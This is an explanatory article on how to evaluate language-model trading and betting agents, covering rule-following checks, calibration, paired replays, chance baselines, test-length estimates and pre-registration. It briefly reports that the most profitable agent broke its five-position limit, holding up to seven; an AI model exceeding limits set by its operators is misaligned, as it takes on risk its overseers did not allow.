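An agent's discipline is easier to measure than the quality of its whole strategy. Naja and colleagues checked whether Hygentra's four agents kept to their declared limits on losses and positions. They found that 97.5% of the money lost on losing trades was within the loss limits set when the positions opened, and that the agents didn't take more risk after losing.

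Following the rules didn't separate good agents from bad ones. The agent that lost money followed its rules about as well as the others, and the most profitable one broke its limit of five open positions, holding as many as seven over a 28-day period. When Naja and colleagues recalculated the results as if every loss had stopped exactly at its limit, the losing agent still lost money.

The tests also provide little evidence about the language models' own discipline. A model chose the direction, stop and target of each trade within limits set by people, but ordinary software executed the exits. A configuration change disabled these automatic exits for 13 days in August, so the protection failed without any new decision by a model. Checking whether an agent follows its rules helps assess whether a system is safe to run, but not whether the agent's strategy is good.

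### Scoring individual decisions

A calibration score uses more of an agent's decisions than its final balance does, because it counts every probability the agent states. In KTD-Fin, agents attached a confidence to each order, and the average gap between confidence and success ranged from 25 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.7 to 43 for ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-2.0. Across the ten models, this gap had almost no correlation with returns or share picking. Doubao had the third-best return despite the worst calibration, so calibration can reveal a fault that doesn't show up in profit.

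Paired replays give several models the same situations, which removes one source of luck. A tie, such as the one between Claude Fable 5 and two versions of Qwen 3.7 in DXRG's 416 replayed decisions, could mean that the models are equally good or that the test isn't sensitive enough to detect a difference. DXRG's measure compares each decision with the best one possible in hindsight, so even a good decision gets a bad score when the price moves unexpectedly.

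In a second part of the experiment, the models had to choose a trade. Their choices ranked between the 48.6th and 50.8th percentile of the available options, where random choice would average the 50th. All three models were therefore choosing about as well as chance, so their tie doesn't show that they would be equally good in a market where skill could increase profit.

Wang compared decisions with chance in a similar way, replacing the share in each purchase or sale 1,000 times with a random one from the same industry on the same day. This kept market conditions the same and changed only the choice of company. On average, the agents' decisions ranked at the 54th percentile of the random ones. Seven of the 91 runs were above the 95th percentile and six were below the 5th, while chance alone would put four or five in each group. The agents' choices within an industry therefore showed no clear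 skill.

Changes in behaviour are much easier to detect than changes in profit. Wang added a rule to GPT-5.6 Luna's prompt telling it to hold 30% cash when the market looked uncertain or weak. With the rule, the agent held on average 30.3 percentage points less of its account in shares than in matching runs without it, and it held less in all six pairs. Six pairs were enough to show that the agent followed the rule, though six returns would be almost no evidence of skill. Barton and colleagues recommend measuring what agents choose before looking at what they earn, because some choices become clear in a day while profits take weeks, but researchers still have to argue separately that those choices were good.

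### A test that could separate skill from luck

A better test would use events that happened after the model's training ended, and spread its bets over many days and unrelated subjects. The table shows roughly how long such a test would need to run, assuming 20 contracts a day at 50 cents each, a correlation of 0.05 between results on the same day, and an 80% chance of detecting a real edge at the usual 5% significance level. The last column uses a stricter standard for a contest with six models, because at least one of six is more likely to look good by luck than a single model is.

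| True edge after costs | Days to test one model | Days to test six models |
|---|---|---|
| 5 cents per contract | 77 | 118 |
| 3 cents per contract | 213 | 328 |
| 2 cents per contract | 478 | 738 |

A large edge would show in profits within about four months, but a small one could take so long to show that newer models would replace the ones in the test. Placing more bets each day helps only up to a point. If the results of same-day bets have a correlation of 0.05 with each other, no number of them can give more information than 20 independent bets. Choosing less closely related events would help more than adding bets.

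Each model should run several accounts with the same prompt, at randomly assigned times. Differences in profit between one model's accounts would show how much luck matters, and only a larger gap between models would be evidence that the models differ. After the first season of Alpha Arena, Nof1 planned to test several prompts in parallel and several variations of each model, according to ForkLog. But in Season 1.5, each model had only one account per prompt.

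Running several accounts with the same model averages out the randomness in its answers, but not the luck in the events it bets or trades on. Five runs of one football season share the same surprising results, so they are much weaker evidence than one run of each of five seasons. Repeated runs can also be expensive. Grady and colleagues put the cost of a single KellyBench run with a model like GPT-5.4 at about $2,000.

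Contests should compare agents with simple traders that face the same prices and costs, including one that never bets, one that bets at random and one that follows a fixed rule. In KellyBench, a standard 1997 statistical model of football scores lost 15.4% over the season, a smaller loss than three of the five language models made. In Wang's replay of 2020, a mechanical trend-following rule gained 67.4%, more than any agent. An agent that can't beat such a rule may have made money, but its judgement added nothing to what the rule would have earned.

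Before each decision, the agent should state a probability, even if it then declines to bet, so that researchers can judge its abstentions. A small practice order at the start would show whether it can use the trading tools. To test forecasting and staking separately, researchers could apply one staking rule to every agent's forecasts, and then give every agent the same forecasts to stake on. An agent that does well in only one of these tests has a problem with the other skill, which its overall profit would not reveal.

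The researchers should also fix their main measure and closing date in advance. Barton and colleagues tested 35 overlapping definitions of a promising trade and found that one seemed profitable, which is about what chance would produce. In another case, as new data arrived, they kept recalculating a p-value, the probability of getting a result at least as strong by chance. It rose from 0.0067 to 0.19 and then fell to 0.0277, so the apparent strength of the evidence depended on when they looked. They have withdrawn three findings, including an apparent trading advantage that came from incorrect timestamps.

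Results should come from the exchange's records and include open positions. Barton and colleagues found that counting only closed positions left out about half of all position histories. An agent that closes its winners and keeps its losers would look much better under that method than it is.
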